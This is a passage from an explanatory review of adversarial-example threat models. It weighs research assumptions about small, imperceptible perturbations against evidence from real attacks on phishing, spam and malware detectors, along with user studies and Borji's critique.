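| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain content or function | An advertisement sent as an image to get past a spam filter |
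| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only attackers who make indistinguishable or content-preserving changes start from an input they did not choose. Other attackers can build an input from scratch, as spammers do when they compose a whole image, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and as of 2018 they had found none. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, since they can deny the attack or keep it going longer. But they can use a visible change if nothing else works. Some broadcast pirates, for example, were already filming a television screen.

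### The scenarios in papers on defences

More than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it within an l_p limit. Gilmer and colleagues say these papers mentioned real situations only occasionally and almost never discussed them at length. They examined five of those situations, and none fitted the rules well.

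The most common example was a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, so they have no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious file or to limit how many of its features they change. An intruder who has to impersonate someone to get past both a camera and a guard would prefer a disguise that fools both.

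In the other two scenarios, human checks would undo the attack. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person who reviewed the photograph would read the correct number. A forger might make a cash machine read too large an amount on a cheque, but a bank teller who compared the picture of the cheque with the transaction would reverse it. An invisible change is therefore most useful where people see the input but do not check the model's output against it.

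Gilmer and colleagues describe their examples as sketches, and they did not study any of these systems closely. They found no case that requires indistinguishability. One may still exist, but the burden of proof is on papers that claim a security benefit from the usual rules.

### Attacks that ignore the norm ball

An attacker who is free to choose the input may not have to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues call it a "test set attack" when someone submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. If the model mislabels a share e of such images, this takes 1/e attempts on average. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network mislabelled 5.2% of unaltered images, so the attack would take about 19 attempts. Adversarial training against l_∞ attacks raised the error rate to 13.2%, which made this attack easier by reducing the average to about eight attempts.

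Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit model. They altered the background freely but left the strokes and nearby pixels unchanged, so the digit stayed legible. The model's accuracy fell to zero. The background changes were so large in every l_p norm that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the digit in a random direction, and needed a median of six tries to fool the model, without access to its weights.

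Goodfellow, who co-wrote this paper and the original FGSM paper, disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh such results. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. FGSM errors meet all three conditions. He recommended choosing a defence based on how often attackers are likely to be present.

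Suppose attackers supply a share q of all inputs, and every mistake costs the same. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a and raises accuracy on attacked ones by b, it reduces the total number of mistakes when

q·b > (1 − q)·a, or q > a/(a + b)

Laidlaw and colleagues' l_∞ training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8 percentage points and raised it under l_∞ attacks by 49, so it raises overall accuracy once attackers supply more than about 14% of inputs. If attackers can also use l_2 changes, move pixels or recolour the image, training raises accuracy under attack by only one point, and the threshold rises to 89% of inputs. The value of the defence depends heavily on whether real attackers keep their changes within the l_∞ bound.

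### How people evade deployed detectors

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence from industry. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords and other private data. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades. The pages the researchers collected include visible changes such as blurred logos and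 added background patterns.

The second case, Facebook's spam detector, shows why a gradient attack may be impractical. The system has four layers, which combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so attackers may not know which of their actions triggered it.

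The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that counting queries leaves out the attacker's time, which is also important. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, they found only three that gave any cost in money.

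More recent papers apply the argument to other systems but add few new observations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that intruders have used gradients to evade network detectors. It adds that such attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

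Attackers can make small changes without computing gradients. Square Attack, for example, uses random search but stays inside a norm ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, in a search that otherwise resembles a gradient attack. The absence of gradients in practice counts against the basic iterative method as a description of real attackers, but not necessarily against a limit on the size of their changes.

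*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence about the size of the changes attackers make. It examines images that criminals used to advertise pornography online, altered to evade automatic filters. The study's slides list added noise, abnormal shapes, transparent boxes and changes of colour, and contrast these images with the small, nearly indistinguishable noise of standard adversarial examples. The images had to attract customers and carry the advertiser's message, but they did not have to look unaltered.

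There is some evidence that attackers use subtler methods. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, an undated entry in the company's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes colour shifts that people do not notice but that can defeat automatic comparison with a genuine login page. It gives no count of such cases and reports no tests with people. It also describes attackers making larger changes to layouts, backgrounds and logos.

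### Attacks that must fool a person as well

In phishing, a person sees the altered input. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step process in which a detector decides whether to block a page and, if it doesn't, the user decides whether to trust it. A security company gave the researchers hundreds of phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of its detector. Most were poorly made, and the researchers expected people to notice that something was wrong. They showed a selection to 126 participants without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, while most people easily recognised others.

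Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, told 470 participants that the study was about phishing and asked them to judge screenshots. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw evasive ones, and both groups also saw genuine pages.

| Type of phishing page | Share of judgements that were correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, made by real attackers | 63% |
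| Evasive, with typing errors added by the researchers | 85% |
| Evasive, with other changes by the researchers | 50–56% |

The other changes were a row of images at the bottom of the page, a visible password and a new background image. A typing error alters very little of the page, but it made people much more suspicious. A new background alters far more, yet only 3 of the 89 comments the researchers analysed on such pages mentioned it. A limit on the size of the change would therefore have ruled out pages with new backgrounds and allowed those with typing errors. Users judge a page by whether it seems genuine, which is also the criterion for Gilmer and colleagues' class of non-suspicious inputs.

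People recognised the real attackers' pages more easily than ordinary phishing, but the changes that helped those pages evade the detector may not be the reason. The attackers' pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands in the study, and the ordinary pages came from an older dataset. People still missed the real evasive pages 37% of the time, even though they had been warned. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach many people, so an attack that has to fool people can still use visible changes.

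### Borji's critique and the replies

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that there is no point in assuming changes are imperceptible. Nobody can inspect every input to a system that runs at scale, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching, so the assumption can't be justified, as it usually is, by saying that someone would notice a visible change and report it. Employing people to look at each of the millions of faces a system checks would defeat the purpose of automating it. He considers mistakes caused by visible changes just as important as those caused by imperceptible ones, and perhaps more common.

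He suggests that researchers are fascinated by imperceptible changes because it feels wrong for a model to make an obvious mistake when the scene has hardly changed. The focus on small changes may also have kept them working on the wrong kinds of model. He would drop the distance limit and call x' an adversarial example of x whenever

g(x') = g(x) and f(x') ≠ g(x)

where f is the model, g gives the true label, and the model labels x correctly. This covers rotation, blur and other changes that preserve the label. Borji would test models over the whole range from faint to severe changes.

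The definition describes the problem better than a norm ball does, but it is much harder to use, because testing whether g(x') = g(x) requires a person or a perfect classifier for every altered image. Gilmer and colleagues explain that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose a norm ball partly to avoid this difficulty. If no change within the ball can alter the class, a researcher can give every image in it the original's label and evaluate a model automatically. Goodfellow and colleagues intended this as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that adversarial training, the best solution at the time, did not seem to carry over.

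A second reply is that small perturbations are worth studying even if no criminal uses them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an error found by an optimiser is still worth removing if possible, but they suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Goodfellow adds that basic research on small changes can expose shortcomings of deep networks and may help security later. Borji grants that adversarial attacks have some uses, such as finding out how a system works. Under his definition, a norm-bounded failure is still a failure, provided the label has not changed.

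A phishing page fails if its victim becomes suspicious, so his claim that people cannot police inputs is too general. The experiments with phishing pages still support his broader point, because many visible changes did not make people suspicious.

### Why case reports may miss small changes

Successful attacks with visible changes show that some attackers do not need small ones. The lack of reported attacks with small changes is much weaker evidence that attackers do not use them, because incident databases contain only attacks that someone has recognised and reported. A picture with a faint perturbation looks like any other picture, so if a model mislabels it, the operator may take this for an ordinary mistake.

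The phishing data may have a similar gap. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe measures how confident it is that a page imitates a known brand. It blocks the page if confidence is high, sends it to human reviewers if confidence is moderate, and treats it as harmless if confidence is low. An attack that lowered confidence far enough would never reach the reviewers. If Apruzzese and colleagues' uncertain pages came from such a queue, their sample left out the most successful attacks.

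The sample was also small, as Apruzzese and colleagues released only 100 evasive pages. Even if these were a random sample and the researchers could recognise every page made with gradients, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. In practice, a screenshot may not reveal how an attacker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and call for forensic research on adversarial examples.
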